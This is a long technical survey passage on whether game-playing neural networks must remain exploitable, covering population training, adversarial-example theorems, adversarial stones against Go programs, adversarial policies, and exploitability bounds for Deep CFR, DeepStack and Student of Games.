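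A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a list of policies for each player. At each step, it computes the best random mixture of the policies on each list, trains a new policy for each player to beat the opponent's mixture, and adds it to that player's list. If every new policy is an exact best response, the process eventually reaches an equilibrium in any finite game. Once neither player can improve by adding a policy, the current mixtures are an equilibrium. But the lists may grow very long before that happens, and a trained network is only an approximate best response.

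There is little evidence about exploitability, because researchers usually report how strong the resulting agents are instead. Czempin and Gleave's experiment is the most direct test. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against a population of opponents that were all learning to beat it, then froze it and trained new adversaries against it. They used two small games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player tries to keep the other away from a target.

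In Laser Tag, new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat ordinary self-play agents that had trained for 25 million. They needed almost twice as many steps to beat an agent trained with a population of 80 opponents. Training that agent took 81 times as much computation as training one agent for the same number of steps, because every opponent trained for as long as the protagonist. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents. Strangely, adversaries of the self-play agents got worse with longer training, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to the adversaries' unstable learning.

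In Simple Push, the defense took much less training. The first attacks on self-play agents failed, so Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game, and a good player would ignore them. But adversaries learned to use them to beat the self-play agents, which had probably seen few messages meant to confuse them. After training against just two opponents, an agent did about as well against new adversaries as self-play agents did against their usual partners. Training against more than two didn't help. Adversaries that trained for twice as long as the agent did slightly better than it.

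Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend much more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions it has. If so, a modest number of opponents might be enough even in Go, but their experiments cover only two small games, which is too few to settle this.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *GARIP* (2026) measured exploitability exactly in Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with three cards. Fictitious play with exact best responses reached 0.043, while three methods that stabilise self-play by keeping the policy near a reference policy reached 0.076, 0.30 and 0.54 at their default settings. In the Coin Game, a larger game where the opponents had to be learned, a newly trained adversary scored −1.72 ± 2.22 against agents trained by ordinary self-play and −0.04 ± 2.84 against agents trained by fictitious self-play. The ranges overlap, so the experiment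 doesn't show which agents were harder to exploit. Fictitious play had a clear advantage only in Kuhn poker, where the best responses were exact, which suggests that finding good opponents may be the hard part.

Training against varied opponents can also slow learning. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), agents learned the card game Big 2 by playing either their current selves or saved earlier versions. With the same limited training budget, agents trained against their current selves scored 43.5% against the hardest of three scripted opponents, and agents trained against earlier versions scored 40.6%. Longer training might reverse this, and scripted opponents don't search for weaknesses.

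### How far networks generalise

The last reply is that a network can handle positions that training never covered, because it has learned general features of the game. There is strong evidence for this. In Ruoss and colleagues' data, a sample of ten thousand human chess games contained 59 distinct positions per game, and ten million games still contained 53 per game, or about 530 million in total. So even after millions of games, a new game consists mostly of new positions. Yet their largest network, with 270 million parameters and no search, reached a rating of 2895 against human players online, which is grandmaster level.

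AlphaZero also generalised well beyond the openings it preferred. When Silver and colleagues started chess games from common human openings, it beat Stockfish from each one. But those openings lead to positions that strong players aim for, and an adversary would look for positions that such players avoid.

Ruoss and colleagues' network did much worse against other programs than against humans. They suggest several possible reasons, including that human and computer ratings aren't directly comparable and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also can't rule out that an opponent would find weaknesses by playing it many times, because it always plays the same move in the same position.

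The coverage argument works only if there are kinds of position where the network generalises wrongly, search doesn't correct the mistake, and an opponent can reach them often enough to profit. The theorems about data coverage don't show that such positions exist in Go. They show only that a training set can look complete to the learner and still omit the one reply that would expose its mistake. An opponent has to look for such a reply to find it, but developers can then add it to the training games, as KataGo's developers did with positions from adversarial games.

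## The high-dimension argument: are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Training on an adversary's games makes a program safe only if opponents eventually run out of positions that it misjudges. According to the high-dimension argument, they never do, because nearly every input with as many components as a Go board is close to one that the network gets wrong. An opponent could therefore always find another mistake near a position that the network handles well.

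The theorems behind the argument come from research on image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation balls

*Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) describes a typical adversarial example. A network trained on more than a million photographs correctly labelled a picture of a golden retriever. After an attack program changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the network labelled the picture a cabbage butterfly.

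A computer stores a picture as a list of n numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and this list is a point in n-dimensional space. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The perturbation ball of radius ε around a picture contains every picture at most ε away from it.

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) say that an input x of class c has an adversarial example if its perturbation ball contains an input that the classifier does not label c. Their theorems also cover other distance measures, such as the number of components that change.

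The definition assumes that everything in the ball really belongs to class c. This is reasonable for photographs, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when every pixel changes by a thousandth, but not for a board game where one stone can decide who wins.

### Concentration of measure on a sphere

On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) south of the equator together cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 100 dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of the same width cover about 84%, and in 1,000 dimensions they cover 99.9%.

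The squares of a point's coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1. With 1,000 coordinates, the average square is 1/1,000, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.03 in size. A point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates, so almost every point on the sphere, including nearly all of the southern hemisphere, lies within 0.1 of the equator.

The same is true of any set that fills half the sphere. An inequality that goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy implies that when one adds all the points within a given distance of such a set, it grows at least as much as a hemisphere would, even if it consists of thousands of scattered pieces. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

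### The theorem and its density constant

Shafahi and colleagues apply this to a classifier that gives every point on the sphere a label. They choose a class c whose label covers at most half the sphere. The density constant V_c is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the whole sphere. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

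1 − V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

The proof starts with all the points not labeled c. They cover at least half the sphere, so the points within ε of them cover nearly all of it. A member of class c is safe only if it lies in the small remainder, and the probability of that is at most V_c times what it would be if the class were spread evenly over the sphere.

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −999 × 0.01/2 = −4.995, and the exponential is about 0.0068. Multiplying by √(π/8), which is about 0.627, gives 0.0042. The bound is therefore 1 − 0.0042 · V_c, and its value depends entirely on how widely the class is spread:

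| Where the class lies | V_c | Lower bound on the share that is misclassified or has an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole sphere | 1 | 99.6% |
| Evenly over a tenth of it | 10 | 95.8% |
| Evenly over a hundredth of it | 100 | 58% |
| Evenly over a cap reaching 57 degrees from its centre | about 3 × 10⁷⁶ | none (the formula is negative) |

When V_c is about 236 or more, the formula gives a lower bound of zero or less, which is uninformative because every probability is at least zero. The cap in the last row would cover 23% of an ordinary globe, but in 1,000 dimensions nearly all of the sphere lies near the equator, outside the cap.

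In that last case, a classifier can avoid adversarial examples completely. If a second class fills the cap on the opposite side, a classifier that divides the sphere at the equator labels every point of both classes correctly, and no change smaller than 0.57 radians alters any of these labels.

Pictures lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, because each number ranges from 0 to 1. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound there:

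1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

U_c is the highest density of the class, on a scale where an even spread has density 1. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found a misprint in the original formula, and the version here is their correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3% in any number of dimensions. But a distance of 1 changes each number less in a larger picture. Spread evenly over a million numbers, it changes each by only a thousandth.

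### Three other theorems from 2018

Three other groups proved related results in the same year. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied data spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a smooth function generates the pictures from random numbers. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues covered any data with strong concentration of measure. The theorems differ in what they assume:

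| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over a sphere | It makes some errors |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function of normally distributed random numbers | None |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Nearly all data lie close to every set of noticeable probability | It makes some errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density below a fixed limit, on a sphere or in a cube | It gives every input a label |

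The assumption about errors matters most for games. Under Shafahi and colleagues' definition, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, because an input from one class may lie close to an input that really belongs to another. Gilmer's and Mahloujifar's groups count only misclassified inputs, so a perfect classifier has none. The second definition is the relevant one for games because a player is exploitable only through real mistakes.

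*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) restates the 2018 theorem in a simple form. Among all sets of inputs whose probability is at least the classifier's error rate, one has the smallest share of data within distance ε of it. That share is a lower limit on the share of data within ε of one of the classifier's errors.

For data spread evenly over a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the set in question is a cap. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, about 80% of all inputs lie within 0.1 radians of an error. If it is wrong on only one input in a million, about 5% do, and under these assumptions an attacker who can make small changes can cause errors on that 5%. The coverage argument describes a similar amplification, but the opponent has to reach the rare position through play.

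### Real pictures occupy very little space

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the number of dimensions is not the main cause of adversarial examples. They enlarged the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST collection by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, and they proved that the smallest change able to fool every possible classifier then exactly doubles in size. Each picture's length as a vector also doubles, so the enlarged digits are no easier or harder to attack than the originals.

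In their experiments, ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on the larger digits. When they also trained on adversarial examples, the difference matched the theorem's prediction, so they conclude that weak training caused the extra vulnerability. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with almost as many dimensions (3,072). The photographs were far easier to attack, probably because they vary more than digits and so fill more of the space.

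Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how much vulnerability could be due to concentration of measure in these two collections. They looked for the set where a classifier's errors would do the least harm, which is the one that contains a fixed share of the pictures and has the fewest others close to it. Nobody can search all sets, so they searched only simple shapes, such as everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the shapes become more complex and the number of pictures grows.

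In most settings, the best available classifiers were far more vulnerable than this limit required, so concentration of measure does not explain the vulnerability of current image classifiers. There may still be no practical training method that can confine a network's errors to the harmless region the search found.

### When a robust classifier exists

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a tiny region, with a volume at most proportional to exp(−nε). A robust classifier is one that remains correct on nearly all inputs when an attacker may move each by up to ε.

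An input is safe from a change of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region with its label. In high dimensions, very little of a region's volume is that far inside. In 1,000 dimensions, shrinking a ball from radius 1 to radius 0.9 leaves 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of its volume, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, and no other region inside that ball would keep a larger share if its boundary moved inward by the same distance. For the classifier to be robust on a class, nearly all members of the class have to fit into what remains.

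Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, an effect that is strongest when data are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localised" instead.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the data are localised and the classes' regions overlap little even after each has grown by 2ε. Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes might occupy the same small region. In one of their examples, one class lies within 0.1 radians of a point P on the sphere, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. Nearly all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 radians from P. A boundary drawn 0.8 radians from P is therefore at least 0.7 radians from every member of the first class and almost every member of the second. This makes the classifier robust, even though the second class is as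 spread out as possible. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous for the first class.

These results mean we can't claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable for all data. Higham points out that to avoid the conclusion of such a theorem, one has to break one of its assumptions, and low-dimensional data are one way to do that.

### Robust networks may have to be enormous

A classifier can be any rule, including a table too large for any computer to store, so proving that a robust classifier exists doesn't show that a network of reasonable size can compute it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that sometimes no network of reasonable size can, even when the two classes are easy to tell apart without an attacker.

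Their construction uses inputs of d numbers between 0 and 1. The first d − 1 numbers mark a point on a grid with K positions in each direction, where K is about 1/(2ε). The last number is slightly above or slightly below 1/2, and Li and colleagues can choose which for each grid point. Inputs whose last number is above 1/2 form one class, and the rest form the other. Without an attacker, a classifier only has to compare the last number with 1/2.

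An attacker can move the last number to exactly 1/2, which removes this clue. A robust classifier then has to identify the class from the grid point alone. Since the choice at each grid point was free, the classifier has to store every choice separately. With ε = 0.05, K is 10, so there are 10 grid points when d is 2 and 10²⁰ when d is 21.

Li and colleagues allow the classifier to fail on a small share of the grid points, which weakens the requirement but does not remove it. For some set of choices, every network with fewer than about

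(2ε)^(−(d−1)/6)

parameters has an error rate under attack that stays above a fixed positive number. For d = 361 and ε = 0.05 this is 10⁶⁰ parameters, ignoring a constant factor. The theorem holds however small the attacker's changes are.

As with the capacity argument, the hard cases may have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses, while pictures of dogs and cats, or won and lost Go positions, may be much more regular.

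They also studied data that vary in only a few ways. A picture of a handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, but researchers have compressed such pictures to about 10 numbers each. Li and colleagues call this intrinsic dimension k and assume that the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface. Under some further conditions on that surface, a robust network needs a size at most roughly exponential in k, with an extra factor of log d in the exponent. For some pairs of classes, exponential growth in k is unavoidable. This is a great improvement when k is 10 and d is 784, but the result does not apply to Go, because Go positions are separate arrangements of stones and do not form a smooth surface.

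Classifying a finite training set robustly is much easier. Li and colleagues showed that a network with roughly N × d parameters can do this for N separated d-dimensional examples. A network can therefore have no adversarial examples near its training data and still have them near new inputs. Developers who repair a Go program by adding an adversary's games to its training may face the same problem.

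### What happens as pictures get larger

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the role of dimension by reducing pictures to several sizes, keeping their content the same, and comparing the results. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and computer-generated pictures that the network had to match to the program that made them.

They first estimated each class's volume by fitting a box around its pictures along their main directions of variation. For the seed photographs at 96 by 96 pixels, the average class had a volume of about exp(−2.91 n), or around 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰, where n is 27,648 (three colours per pixel). At 32 by 32 pixels the average exponent was −0.80 n, so the classes became more localised as the pictures grew. With volumes this small, the density constant is so large that Shafahi and colleagues' bound is negative for changes of any realistic size. The estimates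 are rough, because the method needs more pictures per class than the collections contain, and the researchers made up the shortfall with at least 30,000 altered copies per class.

Larger pictures were easier to attack, although the bounds alone give no reason to expect adversarial examples in them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, combining four designs, four training or defence methods, four picture sizes and the three collections. They measured the average squared change to each number in a picture needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Going from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400 reduced this change about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures.

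For the enlarged digits, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem predicts no reduction in the average change, so the cause must be something that differs between the two cases. Real pictures gain detail at higher resolution, and networks may learn to rely on it. The networks' design and training may also be responsible. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the dimension of the network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network treats as members of a class. This set can have far more dimensions than the set of real members. Its dimension correlates with robustness, and other training methods can reduce it, whereas the number of pixels is fixed. If this explanation is right, adversarial examples depend on the particular network, and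 better training could reduce them even for very large inputs.

### From pictures to positions

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually choose any input in the perturbation ball. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and the victim replies to each one. A position that differs from the current one by two stones may be impossible to reach, or reachable only if the victim plays badly.

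The assumption that a small change leaves the correct answer the same also fails in Go. A group of stones is safe from capture if it surrounds two separate empty areas. A group that surrounds only three empty points in a row, with no escape, becomes safe if its owner plays in the middle and can be captured if the opponent does. Two boards that differ at one point can therefore have opposite winners.

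The usual definition of an adversarial example, which Shafahi and colleagues use, is misleading in Nim. When every heap holds a single counter, adding or removing one heap changes who wins. Under this definition, even a perfect player therefore has an adversarial example next to every such position, although no opponent can exploit it.

For a game, an adversarial example should therefore be a position that the program gets wrong and that is close to one it gets right. The theorems of Gilmer's and Mahloujifar's groups are about errors of this kind, but they apply only if the program already makes errors and the data has strong concentration of measure.

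Their second condition is doubtful for Go positions. Shafahi and colleagues prove a bound for attacks that change at most m of an input's n components, which is the natural way to measure changes on a board:

1 − 2U_c · exp(−m²/n)

The inequality behind it also holds when each component independently takes one of three values, such as empty, black or white. For completely random boards with n = 361, U_c is 1. The formula is negative when m, the number of changed points, is below 16. It gives less than 2% at 16 changed points, 83% at 30 and 99.8% at 50.

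Positions from real games are far from random. Suppose a program and its opponent choose among three sensible moves at every turn of a 250-move game. They can reach at most 3²⁵⁰ final positions out of 3³⁶¹ arrangements, so the density constant is at least 3¹¹¹, or about 10⁵³. The formula then stays negative until the attacker changes 211 of the 361 points, which is more than half the board. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors near the positions that come up in Go programs' games, though this doesn't show that the programs are robust.

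In one respect, an attacker has more freedom in a game. An image attack has to stay within a small distance of the original image, but a Go player makes about 125 moves in a game of 250 and may reach a position unlike any in the training games. A Go program also lacks a defense that Shafahi and colleagues describe for classifiers, which is to decline to label a suspicious image. It has to choose a move or pass, and an unwise pass can lose the game.

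### Extra stones that mislead Go programs

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for adversarial examples in the Go programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually in areas that one player already controlled.

To check that an added stone was meaningless, the researchers used a strong version of KataGo with 800 visits, which they call the examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than ten percentage points compared with a pass. An attack on the value estimate succeeded if the victim's estimate was nearly right for the original position but at least 50 points wrong for the altered one. An attack on the move choice succeeded if the victim chose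 a sound move in the original position but a move that lost at least 50 points in the altered one.

In one position, Black could capture a large white group with a single move, and KataGo found that move. After Lan and colleagues added one stone of each colour in unimportant places, KataGo with 50 visits saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live, a mistake that amateur players could see.

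Without search, all four programs were easy to fool. With two added stones, the attack found a bad move somewhere in 92% to 97% of games, depending on the program. Search helped, as the results for KataGo on 19 self-play games of AlphaGo Zero show:

| Visits | Games with a badly wrong value (two stones) | Games with a losing move (two stones) | Games with a losing move (one stone) |
|---|---|---|---|
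| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% | 79% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% | 21% |

A game counted if the attack worked on any one of its positions, and the search space averaged about 600,000 altered positions per game, so the figures do not mean that most positions have a harmful neighbour. The 68% in the last row is 13 of only 19 games. The search was still feasible. At 50 visits, finding a losing move took about 90,000 evaluations by the victim and 42,000 by the examiner per game.

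Fifty visits is a small number for a match program, and success rates were falling quickly as visits increased. Lan and colleagues did not test thousands of visits, so the table cannot show where the decline ends.

They also asked three amateur players to judge 100 of the examples. The players quickly recognised 90% of the added stones as meaningless. They agreed that all the moves chosen without search were mistakes, but said the same of only 70% of the moves chosen with search, because the remaining errors were subtler. In 10 of 20 games of NoGo, a relative of Go that forbids capturing, the attack found mistakes that a much weaker program could identify, although that program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the victim.

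Part of the weakness came from the networks' input, which includes the most recent moves. The networks had learned to focus heavily on the last move, so an irrelevant one drew attention away from the important part of the board. Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two versions of the same position with different last moves. Without search, this cut the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%, and of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. Adversarial examples that depend on move order are a fault in how the network uses its input, and a network that saw only the board could not have them.

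The greatest limitation is that an opponent cannot simply add these stones. To reach the altered position with the same player to move, both sides have to use up a turn. The victim must waste a stone in the two-stone attack, and either waste a stone or pass in the one-stone attack. If only the opponent wastes a move, the victim gets a free turn elsewhere, which produces a different position. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they found no systematic way to guide a program into the positions they discovered. Their examples show that mistakes exist close to ordinary positions, but they do not give a lower bound on exploitability.

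### How much of the input the opponent controls

In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker has to act within the game. Each player is a simulated robot that observes its own joints and its opponent's. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues then trained an adversarial blocker for 20 million steps to beat it.

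The adversary won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner lost its balance without being touched. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. The adversary therefore worked through what its victim saw, as adversarial images do.

Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the same runner, so odd behaviour alone was not enough. The adversary's postures had to be chosen for their effect on the network, just as changes to a picture usually have to be carefully selected to do harm. Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary beat the retrained runner, this time by tripping it.

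Gleave and colleagues also tested whether an attack works better when the opponent controls more of the victim's input. They compared sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where the opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers in the victim's input, with sumo between four-legged robots, where they make up 15. The adversary won much less often in the four-legged version, which fits the high-dimension argument.

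This evidence is weak because the comparison has only two data points, and the robots differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged robot is probably harder to unbalance than a two-legged one, regardless of what it observes. Results varied even among humanoid sumo wrestlers. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle a kneeling adversary, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

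*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides evidence that such attacks do not need high-dimensional observations. The victim is a simulated robot whose observations are low-dimensional but give it a complete view of its surroundings. The adversary is a simulated human who can influence the robot only by being seen. In a typical failure, the human loiters near a corner and the robot freezes.

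The opponent in Go places about half the stones, so it controls much of the input to the victim's network. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo uses that control over many moves to lead the program into building a large circular group that it then fails to defend. But no step of the attack depends on one position being close to another.

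## Theorems that bound exploitability by approximation error

Limited capacity, thin coverage and adversarial examples are reasons to expect errors in a network, but they don't determine how exploitable those errors make a program. Several theorems bound a program's exploitability by its network's error multiplied by a constant, so exploitability goes to zero if the error does. These theorems are the strongest general reply to the claim that a gap must always remain, but how much they prove depends on how each one measures the error and how large the constant is.

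### A short proof for games without hidden cards

Suppose a program looks at the position after each of its legal moves, estimates the value of each, and plays the move with the highest estimate. Suppose also that every estimate is within ε of the true value under perfect play. The estimate for the best move may be too low by ε, and the estimate for a worse move may be too high by ε, so the program's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best move. The opponent's moves cannot push the program below what perfect play guarantees from there. If the program makes H moves in a game, then

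exploitability ≤ 2Hε

In a dice game such as backgammon, where true values can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, a program that makes 25 moves with errors of at most 0.01 has an exploitability of at most 0.5. To guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.05, the errors must be at most 0.001.

In chess and Go, play can be perfect despite fairly large approximation errors, but a single error that changes the result can lose the game.

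The proof relies on the error bound ε at every position an opponent can bring about against this program, and for every alternative move the program considers there, so a small error in most of these positions is not enough.

### Regret in poker

In poker the right play is a set of probabilities over actions, and a position's value depends on which cards each player might hold. The usual way to find good probabilities is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play whose variants solved limit hold'em almost exactly. At each decision point, the program tracks each action's regret, which is the running total of how much more that action would have won than the program's own mixture did. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets. If the regrets for folding, calling and raising are −2, 3 and 1, it calls with probability 3/4 and raises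 with probability 1/4.

A player's average regret is how much more it could have won per game with the best single strategy in hindsight. If neither player's average regret exceeds r, the players' average strategies over all rounds are within 2r of an equilibrium. With a table of one row per decision point, average regret over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

### Deep CFR and the average error

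*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table with a neural network. In each round, Deep CFR plays through parts of the game for one player at a time, trying every action at that player's turns and sampling one at the opponent's. It stores the resulting regrets and trains a new network from scratch to predict them. At the end, a second network learns the average strategy.

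They proved that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, a player's average regret is at most

(1 + √2/√(ρK)) · Δ|I|√|A| / √T + 4|I|√(|A|Δε)

The terms are:

- |I|, the number of decision points the player can face, counting situations that look the same to the player as one
- |A|, the largest number of actions at any decision point
- Δ, the difference between the highest and lowest payoff
- K, the number of passes through the game in each round
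- ε, the network's average squared error on the stored regrets, minus the lowest average error that any function could achieve

Continued training shrinks the first part of the bound toward zero, but only a more accurate network can reduce the second.

The theorem's bound includes the factor |I|, the number of decision points, because the proof allows the errors at all of them to add up. When there are very many decision points, the total can be large even if ε is tiny. This limits the benefit of requiring only a small average error over stored data, which seems a much weaker condition than small errors everywhere.

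Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second round of betting. It has more than 10⁹ decision points and three actions, and neither player can lose more than 7 big blinds, so Δ is 14. If ε were 0.01 in these units, the second part of the bound would be

4 × 10⁹ × √(3 × 14 × 0.01) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁹ big blinds per game.

A bound of 2.6 billion is useless when the largest possible loss is 7. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 big blinds, ε would have to be about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵.

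Deep CFR's measured exploitability was far lower, at 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, summed over the two seats. A player who folds every hand scores 1,500 on the same scale. Each network had 98,948 parameters, about one ten-thousandth of the number of decision points.

In flop hold'em, a small network plays close to equilibrium even though the game is far too large for it to memorise. The theorem does not explain why, because its bound is about 70 billion times larger than the measured exploitability. The explanation must be how well the network generalises from one poker hand to similar ones.

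### DeepStack and the worst error

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) plays heads-up no-limit hold'em, the two-player form without fixed bet sizes, and never stores a strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it runs CFR on only the next part of the game. At the edge of this look-ahead, a network estimates what each possible hand is worth to each player, given the pot, the cards on the table, and each player's range, which is the probability of each hand that player might hold.

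After acting, DeepStack discards the strategy it just computed. It keeps only its own range and a list of values, one for each hand the opponent might have. At its next turn it solves again using these, under the constraint that no opponent's hand may do better than its listed value. Without this constraint, the sequence of solutions could be easy to exploit even if each one were sensible on its own.

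Moravčík and colleagues proved that, after d of these repeated solutions, exploitability is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

T is the number of CFR rounds in each solution. The constant k grows with the payoff range, the number of decision points in the look-ahead and the square root of the number of actions. The constant j is the number of subgames at the edge of the look-ahead, where the network takes over. The error in a subgame is the sum of the differences between the network's values and the equilibrium values over all the opponent's possible hands. The bound holds only if this error is at most ε in every subgame. If a subgame has several equilibria, the network's values only have to be close to those of one of them.

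The first solution contributes jε, and each later one contributes at most 2jε. Half of that bound comes from the network's errors in the new look-ahead, and half from errors in the opponent's values carried over from the previous look-ahead.

Suppose DeepStack solves once before the first three shared cards (the flop) and three more times later in the hand, so d is 3 and 2d + 1 is 7. There are 22,100 possible flops, so even with a single betting sequence before the flop, j is at least 22,100. Allowing unlimited CFR rounds removes the first term and leaves

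7 × 22,100 × ε = 154,700 ε

Professional players regard winning 50 thousandths of a big blind per game as a sizeable margin. To guarantee an exploitability below that, ε must be under 0.00032 thousandths of a big blind. The flop network's average loss on new situations was 0.034 of the pot. If we treat that loss as a plain error and assume the smallest pot two players can contest (2 big blinds), it equals 68 thousandths of a big blind, about 200,000 times the limit on ε. The real gap is larger, because 0.034 is an average over situations, while ε limits the error in the worst one.

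The calculation is very pessimistic for poker. It counts the program's errors on all 22,100 flops in full, although each hand has only one, dealt at random. Weighting each flop by its probability would remove most of the factor. The same correction can't be made in Go, because the opponent chooses their moves rather than having them dealt by chance.

The theorem also does not cover the program that played against professionals. To let it act within seconds, Moravčík and colleagues limited its look-ahead to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, and they state that the guarantee no longer holds under this limit. They also carried forward the opponent's values from self-play instead of the best-response values used in the proof, because the self-play values had generally produced less exploitable strategies in early tests on smaller games.

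### One guarantee for Go and poker

Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, combined this approach with AlphaZero's. Their program of the same name plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly invisible player. The program's search starts from the current situation and alternates between updating regrets on the tree built so far and adding promising new situations to the tree.

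Two theorems bound the program's exploitability. In the first, the exploitability of a single search over T rounds is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term due to the network's errors, as long as the tree grows in a suitable way. The second extends this to a whole game in which the program searches again at every turn. If the network's values were exactly right, the play would converge to an equilibrium. The guarantee covers Go as well as poker, which seems to contradict the claim that a Go program must always be exploitable.

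Student of Games's results in Go show that a guarantee of this kind implies little about a particular network. With 16,000 simulations per move, the program won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero with 8,000. Assuming each program played each colour equally often, Student of Games's exploitability in Go was at least about 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Schmid and colleagues attribute the defeat to their search being less efficient than AlphaZero's in games without hidden information. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, but in Go the program lacked both the accuracy and the search it would need to benefit from it.

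### From average error to worst error

People who disagree about whether exploitable gaps are permanent can still accept every theorem above. They disagree about whether the approximation error is small where the theorems require it to be.

In the coverage argument, the error at a position s can be as large as L/d(s), where L is the average training error and d(s) is the position's frequency in the training data. The factor that converts average training error into worst-case error is therefore one divided by the frequency of the rarest position that an opponent can force.

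In Go, the opponent's first ten moves allow about 10²⁴ lines. If the training games were spread evenly over these lines, each would have a frequency of 10⁻²⁴, so the average error would have to be below 10⁻²⁴ to guarantee an error below 1 at the end of every line.

No one could confirm such an average by testing. If a program made no mistakes in 5 billion randomly chosen positions, a standard statistical rule would let us conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 3 divided by 5 billion, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That upper bound is about 600 trillion times too high for the guarantee.

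Networks may avoid exploitable gaps by generalising from common positions to rare ones. The gap between Deep CFR's bound and its measured exploitability is good evidence that this happens in limit poker. But a player who misjudges a rare hand in limit poker loses only a few bets, and only when that hand comes up. In Go, misjudging one group can lose the game, and the opponent can try to create that situation every time.

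Developers can also shrink the conversion factor by choosing different training data. Deep CFR tries every action on one player's turns while the other player follows its current strategy. This comes close to the coverage of one-sided deviations that Cui and Du showed to be necessary. Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's networks on 11 million random poker situations with varied ranges, because the search passes through ranges that good players would never have.

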